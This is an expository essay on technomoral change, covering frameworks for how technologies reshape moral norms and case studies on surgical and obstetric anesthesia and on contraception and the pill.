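# Technomoral Change: How New Technologies Have Reshaped Moral Values

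## How a technology can change what people think is right

Technomoral change is change in moral beliefs, norms, concepts or practices in which a technology plays a notable causal part. Smoking is a small, familiar example. In *Nanotechnology and Technomoral Change* (2013), the Dutch philosopher Tsjalling Swierstra recalls that when he was young, it was good manners to offer guests a cigarette. Doing so now would shock them. Doctors saw tumours in smokers' lungs on X-rays, and researchers used computers to find the statistical link between smoking and cancer. Offering a cigarette came to seem harmful rather than hospitable, without anyone having to invent a new moral principle.

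The idea that tools affect morals is old. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates worries that writing will weaken people's memories and give the masses knowledge meant for their rulers. Systematic work on how tools affect morals is much more recent. Philosophers at Dutch universities have done much of it, and most of the examples come from medicine.

In this literature, a value is something people hold to be important or desirable, such as privacy or the relief of pain. A norm is a rule that says what to do or avoid, usually in the service of a value. Swierstra describes the value as the "why" of the norm and the norm as the "how" of the value. For example, trust is a value, and the rule that people should keep their promises is a norm that serves it. In the case of the cigarette, the value of looking after one's guests stayed the same while the norm reversed. *Understanding Technology-Induced Value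 Change* (Van de Poel and Kudina, 2022) treats values as tools for evaluating things, which people carry over from earlier experience and partly share with others. This would explain why values sometimes fit badly when a technology creates a new situation.

Social morality is what a society treats as good, required or forbidden, whether or not it is right to do so. Danaher and Sætra (2023), in *Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change*, discuss only social morality and take no position on whether moral truth ever changes. This restriction matters because a change in social morality doesn't settle whether moral truth has changed too. It may always have been wrong to give a guest something that might kill them, and people simply learned that cigarettes could. Or the hosts who offered cigarettes in Swierstra's youth may have done nothing wrong, and the duty not to offer them arose only when people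 learned of the danger. Kant, as Swierstra reports him, thought real moral change was impossible, since it would mean that people could rightly be condemned today for what was their duty yesterday. For a similar reason, Ibo van de Poel, in *Understanding value change* (2022), separates descriptive accounts of value change from normative ones, and treats whether moral values themselves can change as a normative question.

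No amount of historical evidence that a society came to accept a technology can show that the acceptance was correct, or that the people who objected at the start were confused.

### Four things that can change

People say that "values have changed" when any of several things has happened, and the differences are worth keeping.

A technology can change how people behave without changing their moral beliefs. Danaher and Sætra imagine a girl in a strict religious community. In the past, she might have broken its rules in private with her friends, but now any of them could film her. She may well follow the rules more strictly than her mother did without believing in them any more strongly.

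Verdicts on a particular act can change while the underlying values hold steady, as with the cigarette.

People can change how much weight they give one value relative to others. Car designers used to care chiefly about drivers and passengers, but now the safety of other road users is just as important, according to TU Delft's *How to incorporate changing values in new technology?*. Swierstra thinks most moral change is of this kind. People give rather similar answers when asked which values matter, but they disagree when they have to choose between them. A father who cares about both his daughter's happiness and his family's standing learns which matters more to him only when he can't have both. Swierstra therefore pictures morality as a force field, in which a technology can alter how strongly a norm pulls or how many people feel the pull.

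Finally, a technology can change the concepts people use to make moral judgments. In another of TU Delft's examples, privacy used to mean having a space of one's own and now mostly concerns personal data.

People's moral judgments can differ sharply from their conduct. *Pistols, pills, pork and ploughs* (Hopster, Arora and colleagues, 2022) describes Western attitudes to farm animals as ambivalent. In a 2015 poll, nearly a third of Americans said animals should have the same rights as people, yet meat production and consumption in Europe and Northern America have risen steadily since the 1960s. There has been at least the start of a moral revolution in how people judge the treatment of animals, but it is hard to see much sign of one in how they act.

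### From routine to argument, and sometimes back

Swierstra's account of how technologies change morality starts from the American pragmatist John Dewey's observation that most of morality consists of routines so obvious that nobody notices them. For example, something is wrong with a person who has to deliberate about whether to murder an annoying colleague, even if they decide against it on moral grounds. Swierstra reserves "ethics" for the conscious reflection that starts when a routine stops working smoothly, because people have stopped obeying it, no longer agree on it, or find that it conflicts with something else they value.

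A settled routine is destabilized when it is loosened in this way, and technologies can easily cause this. Norms usually rely on sanctions as well as persuasion, and a device may let people escape the sanctions. Swierstra's example is a capsule, sold first in parts of Asia and later in the Middle East, that releases artificial blood so that a bride can appear to be a virgin on her wedding night. Where families punish premarital sex by shaming the woman, cancelling the marriage or worse, the capsule lets her avoid the punishment. Abdel Moati Bayoumi, a religious authority, objected that it encouraged illicit sex.

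People then argue about the norm, and the outcome is open. Defenders of the old norm may win, the norm may weaken, or people may reinterpret it. If one answer becomes widely accepted and starts to seem obvious, a new routine has formed and people reflect on the question less. The result is hard to predict. The capsule, for example, lets a woman break the virginity rule, but it also lets everyone keep professing the rule without an open confrontation. Swierstra doesn't claim to know whether it undermines the norm or helps it last.

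Swierstra's sequence seems about right as a description of modern controversies, but it doesn't cover everything. Hopster and colleagues discuss research by the economists Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn on the plough, which takes more upper-body strength than the hoe or digging stick and is harder to combine with looking after children. In cultures that farmed with ploughs before industrialization, men did most of the fieldwork. The descendants of those cultures now have less equal gender norms, and fewer women in paid work, in parliaments and among the owners of firms, than the descendants of hoe cultures. The effect is small, as one would expect after so long, but it remains after controlling for income, religion, family structure and inheritance rules. The plough seems to have sustained a moral order for centuries, and people need never have argued about it. Swierstra's sequence fits best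 where a technology arrives quickly enough for people to notice the strain.

### Six mechanisms

According to Danaher and Sætra, a technology can put a routine under strain by altering any of six things. They don't claim that their list is complete or that any item matters more than the others.

1. It changes people's options, usually by adding to them. Someone away from a landline was simply out of reach, whereas someone with a mobile phone who doesn't pick up has chosen not to, and may have to explain why.
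2. It changes the cost of choosing one way or another. An anonymous comment box lets people insult a stranger with little fear of retaliation.
3. It makes new relationships possible. People form friendships online, and then have to work out whether it is all right to drop such a friend without a word.
4. It changes what people in a relationship expect of one another. Once everybody has email on their phone, a colleague who waits until Monday to reply can seem rude.
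5. It changes who holds power in a relationship. Car buyers who can compare prices online are harder to bully, and the sociologist Stephen Barley found that American salespeople dealt with them more honestly.
6. It changes what people perceive. A monitor that reveals an irregular heartbeat gives whoever reads it a reason to intervene.

Danaher and Sætra call changes in options and costs "decisional", the next three "relational" and the last "perceptual". These categories overlap. Expectations within a relationship change largely because options and costs have changed, and a change can affect people's moral beliefs only if someone perceives it.

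A new technology can create duties by giving people new options. Philosophers commonly hold that "ought implies can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do what they are unable to do. A person who can't swim has no duty to dive in after someone who is drowning, but may have one after learning to swim. Swierstra therefore adds that "can" sometimes implies "ought". When a technology makes something doable, people can no longer excuse themselves by saying they were unable to do it, and others may ask them to justify not using the technology. A technology can also give one person an option by taking one away from someone else. An alcohol interlock, which stops a drunk driver from starting the car, gives a court a new power and takes a choice away from the driver.

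People may misjudge the downsides of a choice for decades. Danaher and Sætra hypothesize that technologies tend to reduce a choice's immediate downsides while increasing those that come later or fall on someone else. Long-haul holidays seemed innocent when their benefits were obvious and few people understood what the flights did to the climate. If they are right, people will reach some moral judgments about a technology only long after it has become part of ordinary life.

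The list identifies ways a technology can change moral values, but it doesn't predict the direction of the change. Washing machines are an example. The economist Jeremy Greenwood argues that domestic appliances cut the hours women spent on housework, made careers outside the home feasible, and in time led people to expect women to have them. The sociologists Shehan and Moras argue that the machines raised standards of cleanliness, so women did more laundry and stayed at home to do it. Both accounts involve the same mechanism, changed expectations within the household, but the expectations change in opposite directions. Danaher and Sætra decline to choose between the accounts, and their taxonomy gives no way of choosing, which limits its use for prediction.

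Most technologies also work through several mechanisms at once. The moral effect of the smartphone is hard to isolate because the device adds the option of recording everything, makes it easier to keep in touch, brings distant people (and perhaps the device itself) into one's circle, raises the expectation of a quick reply, lets citizens film the police, and encourages people to see a pleasant evening as material for an audience.

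### Concepts as go-betweens

*Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change* (2025), a reply to Danaher and Sætra by Jeroen Hopster and a co-author, proposes amending their account to include the concept that often links a new option or perception to a moral conclusion. The moral effect depends on this concept. The paper's term for this is conceptual mediation, and its examples are "reproductive autonomy" and "brain death". The concept of brain death gave doctors and families a way to classify patients whom ventilators kept breathing.

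The reply describes a second-order process that channels the moral implications of the changes Danaher and Sætra list, rather than adding a seventh mechanism to their six. Roughly, a device produces a situation, and people bring that situation under a concept, which they may have to stretch or invent. The concept already has rights and duties attached to it, or acquires them, and these then apply to the situation.

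Out-of-hours email fits the pattern, though the reply does not use it as an example. Phones created pressure to answer work email at night, which people at first saw as an annoyance. Once they began to speak of a right to switch off, they had a claim against their employers, and some countries have since passed laws against managers expecting answers outside working hours.

People have more trouble judging a new technology when no existing concept fits it. Hopster and Löhr distinguish several kinds of conceptual disruption, including gaps, where people lack the concept they need to describe or evaluate something new, and overlaps, where more than one existing concept could apply to the same case. *Do New Technologies Change Our Moral Norms?* (Hillenbrink and Löhr, 2026) mentions autonomous weapons, which make the concept of responsibility harder to apply. *Disruptive technologies, engineered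 concepts, and normative guidance* (Halsband, 2025) describes the practical problem as disorientation, because the concept people used to decide what to do no longer guides them.

Danaher and Sætra had already noted that ventilators led to a new definition of death, and they count new mental models among the changes in perception. But they treat the new definition as the end result of the process, while the amendment places it in the middle. If technology changes moral views through concepts, two societies with the same machines could reach different verdicts because one adopted the concept and the other refused it. It would also mean that people who argue over definitions may be deciding the moral question, whether they intend to or not.

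### What a claim of technomoral change has to establish

It is surprisingly hard to show that a technology changed a society's morals. Doing so requires finding out what people believed before, what those who thought about the technology in advance expected, what then changed and how much of that change the technology caused, and who still dissents.

It can be hard to establish what people valued before they adopted a technology. Hopster and colleagues describe this problem in the case of the plough. Nobody knows whether the peoples who took it up had been fairly egalitarian hunter-gatherers or herders whose gender norms were already unequal. The plough may explain why societies that adopted it now differ from those that didn't, but it is much less clear that it changed the morals of the people who adopted it.

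People's past expectations of a technology show what prior reflection can do. Prior reflection means moral argument, inquiry or regulation before deployment, when a technology passes from experiment into ordinary use. Some philosophers have hoped for a great deal from it, including a "long reflection" in which humanity would work out what is valuable before taking irreversible steps. Swierstra points to a weakness in the more ordinary kind. Promoters say that a new technology will serve existing values and opponents say that it threatens them, but neither side considers that those values may change.

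The most disputed question about a moral change is usually what caused it. By the middle of the nineteenth century duelling had died out in Britain, along with an aristocratic idea of honour. The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah argues that duels lost their purpose partly because businessmen and tradesmen took them up, so that fighting one no longer marked a man as a gentleman. Hopster and colleagues suggest that pistols made this possible. Aristocrats owned swords and had learned to fence as boys, but pistols were easier to get and took less skill to use.

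Robert Shoemaker, the historian on whom Hopster and colleagues rely for much of the detail, rejects the part of this explanation about class. In his London data for 1660–1724 and 1775–1800, the vast majority of duellists were gentlemen in both periods, although the share of others rose. His own explanation is a gentler conception of manhood and the growing appeal of lawsuits and newspaper statements as ways to defend a reputation. Hopster and colleagues acknowledge the disagreement, and they say they do not endorse technological determinism, the view that a society's technology fixes its culture and norms. A technology may merely enable a change that people already wanted, trigger one, or tip a balance that was close, and each of these claims needs its own evidence.

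A new routine can form without consensus. *A Pluralistic Model of Technology-Driven Value Change* allows for polarization, in which a society ends up with value schemes that it can't easily reconcile. Swierstra stresses that many people keep their old convictions after a new device has spread. Their reasons matter as well as their numbers, because someone who has never encountered the technology and someone who has lived with it for years may raise the same objection on very different evidence.

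## Anesthesia and the debate over relieving pain

Hardly anyone now thinks patients should feel the pain of surgery when a reasonably safe anesthetic is available. When anesthetics first appeared in the 1840s, respected doctors argued at length about whether to use them, especially in childbirth. Their surviving letters and pamphlets record what they thought pain was for and how much risk they would accept to relieve it.

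### Surgery before ether

John Mann writes in *Chemistry World* that a patient facing amputation in the eighteenth century had little more than alcohol and laudanum, a tincture of opium, for pain relief. According to Firth (2022), in *Ether Day Revisited*, surgeons before 1846 still generally operated with minimal or ineffective pain relief. They had to work quickly because the patient was struggling.

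People had long wished to relieve the pain of surgery. The Edinburgh obstetrician James Young Simpson searched the older medical literature and found several writers, including Pliny and Ambroise Paré, who described giving narcotics before an operation. He found nobody who had tried to do the same for women in labour or even suggested it was possible. Simpson had an interest in being first, but if he was right, the idea of abolishing labour pain was new.

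The chemist Humphry Davy came close to surgical anesthesia in 1800. While testing nitrous oxide with the physician Thomas Beddoes in Bristol, he noticed that breathing it eased a toothache. *Technology's Stories* recounts that on page 556 of his book about the gas, he suggested it might be useful in operations that involved little blood loss. Neither man pursued the idea, and historians have argued about why ever since. Mann argues that the gas's popularity as an amusement hid its medical value. Another explanation is that surgeons thought pain was useful during an operation, partly because it showed that the patient was still alive.

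The experience of Horace Wells, a dentist in Hartford, Connecticut, suggests a more ordinary reason. Wells had one of his own teeth pulled under nitrous oxide in 1844, repeated the experiment on twelve or fifteen patients, and went to Boston that December to tell the medical faculty. When he demonstrated the method to a medical class, the gas bag was removed too soon, the patient said he felt some pain, and the audience denounced the demonstration as a fraud. In his 1847 tract, which Vandam (1988) reprints in *Controversies in Anesthesia*, Wells wrote that he had urged physicians and surgeons to try the gas but that all of them were afraid of doing serious injury with it. He was writing to claim credit for the discovery, so his account is partisan, but nobody in it defends pain. The men he describes thought painless surgery was impossible or dangerous, and Davy's contemporaries may well have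 thought so too.

### Ether, then chloroform

The demonstration that did convince people took place at the Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston on 16 October 1846. William Morton, a dentist whom Wells had taught, gave ether to Edward Gilbert Abbott before an operation. *Surgical operations at Massachusetts General Hospital in 1846 and 1847* (Andrew, Gitlin and Desai, 2022) dates "tremendous changes" in surgery from that day. Crawford Long, another American, had used ether in 1842, but few people knew of it. Morton worked in a public operating theatre, and the surgeon Henry Bigelow quickly published a series of cases that included four operations there.

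Simpson took up anesthesia in childbirth in 1847. His *Account of a New Anaesthetic Agent*, presented to Edinburgh's Medico-Chirurgical Society on 10 November, proposed chloroform as a substitute for ether in both surgery and midwifery. He wanted doctors to use anesthesia regularly in labour. *John Snow's Practice of Obstetric Anesthesia* (Caton, 2000) reports that virtually every leading obstetrician in Western Europe and the United States replied that it was dangerous and unnecessary in a normal delivery.

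They had some reason to be wary. Simpson's first paper described only six patients. He poured the drug onto a cloth over the woman's face, paid little attention to the dose, and kept her unresponsive from the first stage of labour until after she had delivered the placenta.

### What the objectors said

Some doctors thought that pain was useful. The surgeon Bransby Cooper believed that it prepared injured parts to repair themselves. Farr (1980), in *Early opposition to obstetric anaesthesia*, finds that the objections rested mainly on a wish to keep pain, which objectors thought was necessary for survival or helpful in diagnosis. Charles Meigs, a professor in Philadelphia and Simpson's best-known opponent, told the Boston obstetrician Walter Channing in April 1848 that labour pain had a "needful and useful" connection with the power to give birth. He added that if he was right, no statistics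 ought to convince him. Meigs thought that pain was part of how labour worked, not that it was good in itself, and he promised to admit that he had changed his mind if Channing's forthcoming book overcame his objections.

The danger of death worried doctors more, and Meigs and Simpson had argued about it earlier that year. In a letter of 23 January, Simpson told Meigs that most of his Edinburgh colleagues used chloroform constantly in midwifery. He wrote that several hundred thousand people must already have taken it without an accident. He predicted that in ten or twenty years its most bitter opponents would be amazed at their own "professional cruelty".

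Meigs replied with a physiological argument. The French scientist Pierre Flourens had shown in animals that ether and chloroform shut down parts of the brain one after another. If the drug reached the medulla oblongata, at the base of the brain, the animal died. Meigs believed that the order varied from patient to patient, so a doctor could never be sure of stopping in time. He said that if he gave chloroform to a thousand women merely to spare them the pain of an ordinary labour, and killed one, he would feel remorse for the rest of his life.

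Meigs and Simpson disagreed about both the size of the risk and the size of the benefit. Meigs thought labour pain was less of an inconvenience than people supposed, whereas Simpson saw a great deal of needless suffering. Their evidence could not settle even the size of the risk. Channing's 1848 book collected 581 cases, and he knew of no disaster from anesthesia in labour. But if the true death rate had been Meigs's one in a thousand, a series of that size would still have contained no deaths more than half the time. Simpson's hundreds of thousands of cases would have been enough to settle the question, but that figure was only a guess. Newspapers were soon reporting deaths in surgery, and one doctor told Channing that patients and their friends had sometimes hesitated to use anesthesia since then.

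A third objection concerned the patient's will. Some American critics called anesthesia an abuse of medical power, and one of Simpson's own stories shows what they might have meant. A boy had fallen and hurt his thigh so badly that he shrieked at a touch and would not let the doctor examine him. The doctor chloroformed him at once, found that the bone was broken, and kept him under until he had set the leg. Simpson described this to Meigs as a "beautiful application" of the drug. It was surely good for the boy's leg, but it also let the doctor override his refusal. By contrast, some of the doctors who wrote to Channing gave ether only when the patient asked for it.

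### Did the churches object?

Farr searched the sources of the period for religious objections to anesthesia and concluded that religious opposition was "no more than a myth of historiography". In the familiar story, the churches led the resistance because in Genesis 3:16 God tells Eve that she will bring forth children in sorrow. In December 1847, Simpson published a pamphlet answering religious objections. On Farr's account, Simpson was preparing for objections that never came, and later writers took his pamphlet as proof that people had raised them.

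The clergy whose views are on record mostly support Farr's view. According to *Military Opposition and Religious Objections*, Thomas Chalmers of the Free Church of Scotland supported anesthesia in writing. The Archbishop of Canterbury, John Bird Sumner, left no condemnation of it, and his daughter had it in childbirth. Channing wrote to many doctors and attributes the religious objection to one of them.

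Still, calling religious opposition to anesthesia a myth goes a little too far. One pamphleteer who favoured chloroform said that he met religious objections almost daily, chiefly from women themselves. In 1849 the editors of a Canadian medical journal took the issue seriously enough to ask Abraham De Sola, Canada's first rabbi, what the verse meant. He answered that the Hebrew referred to toil rather than pain (Cohen, 1996, *Doctor James Young Simpson, Rabbi Abraham De Sola*).

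A casebook from Edinburgh's maternity hospital records markedly more anesthesia in the eleven months after Simpson's pamphlet than in the eleven months before. Simpson may have overcome real scruples, but chloroform had arrived only about six weeks before the pamphlet and could explain the rise by itself. Farr seems to be right that no church campaigned against anesthesia. That doesn't rule out private scruples, which a frightened woman in labour was unlikely to publish.

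### How obstetricians came round

Farr estimates that the opposition lasted less than fifteen years, and Caton estimates about ten. Many historians credit Queen Victoria with ending it. She had chloroform for the birth of her eighth child on 7 April 1853 and was delighted with it. Caton gives more of the credit to John Snow, the London physician who administered the chloroform.

Snow kept notes on more than 4,000 anesthetics and tested the effects of different concentrations. In childbirth he waited until the woman was close to the second stage of labour, when she begins to push, and he gave her much less than Simpson would have. Many of his patients were still partly conscious and could push when told to. This partly eased fears that anesthesia would stop labour or kill the patient. Francis Ramsbotham, who had written a popular textbook, had opposed anesthesia in childbirth, but after working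 with Snow he wrote that the casualties had been "astonishingly few".

Caton admits that no one can know what changed the minds of the Queen's doctors. They had given her no anesthetic when she had her seventh child in 1850, and they worked with Snow on various cases over the next three years, so the timing fits his explanation. The Queen's example seems to have affected patients more than doctors. Women in labour made up 2 of Snow's 462 patients in the year before the royal birth and 16 of 487 in the year after, and several of the 16 were titled. Most women noticed no difference, because few gave birth in a hospital or with a physician.

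### Whose pain was worth the risk

American doctors had trained in a tradition that opposed relieving pain if doing so put life at any risk. Pernick (1983), in *The calculus of suffering in nineteenth-century surgery*, describes how a new school of medicine came to accept weighing pain relief against the risk to life. Better anesthetics and new statistics on drug safety made this possible. Doctors also faced pressure from rival healers and from a public that thought them callous.

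If a drug is equally dangerous for everyone, this reasoning favors giving it to the patients who would otherwise suffer most, and doctors believed that people differed greatly in how much they suffered. NYU's *A Calculus of Suffering*, a summary of Pernick's book, reports that they thought women were more sensitive to pain than men, the rich more than the poor, the young more than the old, and white people more than Black people and American Indians. They also ranked procedures, judging that the amputation of a major limb called for an anesthetic more than a natural birth did.

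Surgeons acted on these beliefs. Records from the Massachusetts General Hospital, where Abbott had been given ether, and from elsewhere show that they chose which patients to anesthetize and operated on the rest without anesthesia.

A surgeon could reason like this without thinking that a labourer's agony mattered less than a lady's, if he believed that the labourer hardly felt the knife. This belief was convenient, and surgeons may often have started with contempt for the patient and found a physiological justification afterwards. But the stated disagreement was about how much different patients felt, which was hard to check because nobody can feel another person's pain.

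### Pius XII on pain and the dying

Religious doubts about pain relief persisted a century later. On 24 February 1957, Pope Pius XII answered three questions from the Italian Society of Anesthesiology. In *Address of the Holy Father Pio XII*, he noted that some Christians still rejected pain relief entirely because it seemed to contradict the ideal of Christian heroism.

The society first asked whether people have a general duty to accept physical pain. Pius said they do not. He argued that human beings kept the right to master the forces of nature after the Fall, and he had already ruled in 1956 that Genesis 3:16 did not oblige a mother to refuse pain relief. In his view, Christians may freely choose pain because it can help them towards self-mastery, but it can also get in the way of greater goods, and nobody has to accept it for its own sake.

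He then turned to the loss of consciousness. He argued that people have a duty to act rationally, so they may not dull their minds merely for pleasure. But sleep suspends reason every night without any wrong, and he thought surgery justified doing the same with drugs. He worried, though, that drugged patients might give away secrets, or that others might take advantage of them while they were unconscious.

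The last question was about dying patients, including those whose lives the drugs would probably shorten. Pius allowed the drugs if nothing else would work, the patient wanted them, and the patient had carried out any serious duties, such as making a will or confessing. The doctor had to intend relief, not death, and the relief had to be in reasonable proportion to the time lost. Theologians call this reasoning double effect. Pius ruled out giving a drug to bring on death and anesthetizing dying people against their will.

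Pius therefore accepted anesthesia while still holding that suffering can have value. He denied that this value created a general duty to suffer, and he let patients decide whether to bear pain they could lawfully avoid.

### Operating on newborns

Newborn babies had surgery under very little anesthesia well into the 1980s, again because doctors worried about safety. *Does halothane anaesthesia decrease the metabolic and endocrine stress responses* (Anand, Sippell and colleagues, 1988) attributes the widespread use of nitrous oxide and a muscle relaxant alone to concern about side effects. Nitrous oxide is a weak anesthetic. A muscle relaxant keeps a baby still without dulling pain, which prevents the crying and struggling that might have alerted the surgeon.

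Anand and two co-authors had tested this regimen the year before, in *Randomised trial of fentanyl anaesthesia in preterm babies undergoing surgery* (1987). Sixteen preterm babies needed an operation to close the ductus arteriosus, a blood vessel near the heart that should shut by itself after birth. All received nitrous oxide and the muscle relaxant curare. Eight, picked at random, also received fentanyl, a powerful opioid. The researchers measured adrenaline and other hormones, along with blood sugar and lactate, to gauge each baby's stress response to the surgery. The babies who had no fentanyl showed much larger stress responses and had more circulatory and metabolic complications afterwards.

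This was a small trial, and it did not measure pain. Stress hormones can rise in a patient who feels nothing. *Anesthesiology* reprinted the abstract in 2019 under the title *Discovering Pain in Newborn Infants*, a stronger claim than hormone levels can support. Most directly, the trial suggested that withholding stronger drugs, which doctors had done to protect babies, could harm them. A second trial, in which some of 36 newborns received the anesthetic halothane, also suggested this.

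Doctors now often give fentanyl to newborns, partly because it blocks these stress responses. But babies become tolerant to it faster than to morphine and then need higher doses.

### A changed value or a changed belief?

The change in the treatment of newborns required no new moral principle. Doctors already wanted babies to suffer less and survive, and they changed their practice when they learned that stronger anesthesia might help with both. This part of the history of anesthesia resembles the history of the cigarette, in which people changed their moral judgment after learning a fact, but other parts do not.

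Chloroform doesn't fit this so well. For more than fifty years, as Vandam recounts, doctors argued about why patients sometimes collapsed suddenly while breathing it. They kept using it all that time, knowing it would kill a few of their patients. Work on cats by A. Goodman Levy eventually showed that the heart could go into ventricular fibrillation, quivering instead of pumping blood, and that this happened under light anesthesia, the kind Snow had favoured for labour.

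Doctors could justify the risk of anesthesia in surgery without valuing comfort any more than before, because it also saved lives by making long and delicate operations possible. Normal births are a better test of whether their values changed, since chloroform offered the mother little except pain relief. A doctor who gave it to her accepted a small risk of death in return for less pain, which Meigs had refused to do. Ether and chloroform relieved pain at a low enough risk for this trade-off to be worth considering. Over the following decades, much of the profession came to accept it, giving pain relief more weight relative to preserving life than they had before.

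Their patients may have weighed the two that way all along. Meigs told Simpson that several women in labour had asked him for the drug and he had refused.

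## Contraception and sexual morality

People who opposed contraception feared that it would loosen sexual morality. It very probably did, but many people in later generations didn't think this was a bad thing. The dispute over chloroform in childbirth was different, because the doctors who opposed it feared that it would kill their patients, and John Snow could partly answer them with his results.

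### The churches before the pill

Until 1930 nearly every Christian church condemned contraception, even within marriage. The bishops of the Anglican Communion condemned it at their Lambeth Conferences of 1908 and 1920. At the 1930 conference they voted 193 to 67 to permit it for married couples who had a clear moral duty to limit or avoid having children and a sound reason not to abstain from sex. They still condemned using it out of selfishness or mere convenience. Pope Pius XI reaffirmed the Catholic ban on December 31, 1930.

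The same Lambeth Conference declared that sex outside marriage was a grave sin whether or not the couple used contraceptives. The bishops thought more unmarried people were using contraceptives because they had less fear of the consequences, and asked for laws to restrict contraceptive sales.

Young people's sexual norms had already changed so much in the 1920s that people began to speak of a "sexual revolution", and Hopster and colleagues note that scholars give contraception a large part in that change too. But the contraceptive methods of the time were unreliable. Greenwood and Guner (2010), in *Social Change*, cite records of married couples who came to a New York birth control clinic between 1925 and 1929. Within a year, condoms had failed 45% of them and withdrawal had failed 59%, mainly because people thought partial withdrawal worked as well as complete withdrawal.

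### The reformers who paid for the pill

Margaret Sanger wanted to change sexual morality long before the contraceptive pill existed. In about 1914 she published *Family Limitation*, a pamphlet that described condoms, douches and suppositories, and the authorities prosecuted her for it. In 1916 she opened the first birth control clinic in the United States, in violation of state law, and the police raided it nine days later. Sanger and her allies wanted women to be able to enjoy sex without risking pregnancy. They also hoped to reduce abortion and change ideas about the roles of men and women.

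According to *The Power of the Pill* (Goldin and Katz, 2002), Sanger persuaded the heiress Katharine McCormick in 1950 to fund research on an oral contraceptive. In 1953 McCormick promised the biologist Gregory Pincus that she would pay for his project until it was finished. Pincus and the gynaecologist John Rock ran the first tests in 1954. The US Food and Drug Administration approved the drug for hormonal and other medical disorders in 1957 and as a contraceptive in 1960.

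Sexual morality was therefore already in dispute before the pill arrived. Some people rejected the prevailing morality and paid for the pill's development to help others live differently. Hopster and colleagues call contraception an enabling technology for this reason. But most of the people whose views changed afterwards had never belonged to Sanger's movement, so its goals alone can't explain the change.

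Married women adopted the pill quickly. By 1965, 41% of American wives under 30 who used contraception were on it. Single women had more trouble getting it. In 1960, 30 states banned advertisements about birth control and 22 had some general ban on selling contraceptives. The Supreme Court struck down Connecticut's ban on contraceptive use in 1965, ruling that it violated married couples' privacy, but did not strike down Massachusetts's ban on sales to unmarried people until 1972. Before the late 1960s, no state allowed a doctor to prescribe the pill to an unmarried minor without her parents' consent. To get a prescription, some women told their doctors that they were engaged or that their periods were irregular.

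### The Catholic decision

The pill raised a new question for Catholics because it put no physical barrier between husband and wife. The Church already let couples with good reasons confine sex to the infertile days of the month. John Rock, a Catholic who helped develop the pill, argued that it only extended this infertile period.

Pope John XXIII set up a commission on birth control in 1963, and his successor, Paul VI, enlarged it. In 1966 a large majority of its members advised that married couples could legitimately use contraception. They thought that a marriage as a whole should be open to children, but that every sexual act within it did not have to be. A minority replied that the Church could not have been wrong for so long about something it had taught so firmly.

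Paul VI sided with the minority. In his July 1968 encyclical *Humanae Vitae*, he argued that sex both unites a couple and can create life, and that people may not deliberately separate the two, so each act must remain open to conception. Couples could still limit sex to the infertile days, because this used a natural rhythm rather than obstructing one. A woman could also take a drug that prevented conception as a side effect if she needed it to treat an illness. Pius XII had said something similar about painkillers that shorten life.

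In the encyclical, Paul VI also warned that contraception would make infidelity easier and lower moral standards generally, that men would lose respect for women and use them for their own pleasure, and that governments might impose contraception on their citizens.

### The cost of taking the risk

Danaher and Sætra use contraception as a leading example of how a technology changes morals by changing the cost of a choice. The reasoning is easy to put into numbers. Suppose a couple expect a benefit *b* from a year of sex outside marriage. Let *p* be the chance of a pregnancy during the year, and *c* the cost of a pregnancy in the same units as *b*. If nothing else matters to them, the risk is worth taking when

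*b* > *p* × *c*, or equivalently when *c* < *b*/*p*.

Without contraception, the chance of pregnancy, *p*, is about 0.85, so the couple should abstain if the harm from a pregnancy would be more than about 1.2 times the benefit of sex. It probably would be for an unmarried woman in 1900, who might lose her job and her chance of marrying. When *p* is 0.05, the couple can accept harm of up to 20 times the benefit.

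The drop from 0.85 to 0.05 compares a couple who use nothing with a couple who use the pill, and it exaggerates what happened to people on average. Some couples were careful in 1900, and others still used nothing in 2002. Greenwood and Guner weight each method by how many people used it when they first had premarital sex, and they arrive at an average yearly risk of 72% in 1900 and 28% in 2002. (Nobody recorded what unmarried people did in 1900. They assume that as many used nothing as in the early 1960s, and that the rest chose methods in the same proportions as married couples of the 1930s.)

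| Situation | Yearly risk of pregnancy | Largest cost worth risking |
|---|---|---|
| No contraception | 85% | 1.2*b* |
| Average, 1900 | 72% | 1.4*b* |
| Condoms, late 1920s | 45% | 2.2*b* |
| Average, 2002 | 28% | 3.5*b* |
| Condoms, 2002 | 14.5% | 6.9*b* |
| The pill | 5% | 20*b* |

On these averages, the tolerable cost rose about two and a half times, compared with seventeen times for a couple who went from no method to the pill. Much of the improvement came from more people using any method at all. The share who used none fell from 61% in the early 1960s to 21% by 2002, and that 21% accounted for nearly two thirds of the remaining risk.

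The formula ignores disease, shame, and the belief that sex outside marriage is wrong in itself. It also gives the man and the woman the same *c*, although a man could often avoid the consequences of a pregnancy. Fear of pregnancy cannot have been the only reason for the old rules, because people also objected to sex between two men and to a widow past menopause taking a lover, and *p* has always been zero in both cases.

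### How much the pill did

Greenwood and Guner build a fuller model on the same idea. In the model, people differ in how much they want premarital sex and look for partners who share their attitude, so one social group abstains and another does not. As contraception makes sex less risky, people whose desire now outweighs the risk move into the second group. The model reproduces the large rise in the share of American women who had had premarital sex by age 19, from 6% in 1900 to about 75% in 2002.

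Greenwood and Guner chose the spread of desires to make the model match those two figures, so the path between them is a better test. The model's rise is slow at first and steepest after 1960, as the real one was, but it lags behind. The model gives 34% for 1970, when the true figure was 51%.

Greenwood and Guner also use the model to estimate what would have happened without a particular method. They estimate that legal abortion accounts for about a quarter of the predicted rise by 1990. This is not an independent measurement, because they chose the cost of an abortion, about a twelfth of the cost of a birth, to make the model fit the data as well as possible. The pill accounts for 1 percentage point of the 75% in 2002. Only 16% of women were using it when they first had sex, and if all of them had switched to condoms or some other method, the average yearly risk would have risen from about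 28% to about 30%.

This calculation probably understates the pill's importance. Women had to start taking the pill a month or two before having sex, so it was badly suited to an unplanned first time. Goldin and Katz cite a 1976 survey in which 73% of single women aged 18 and 19 who had ever used contraception had taken the pill. The calculation also assumes that every woman on the pill would otherwise have used another contraceptive, which seems optimistic for the early 1970s, when more than half used nothing the first time.

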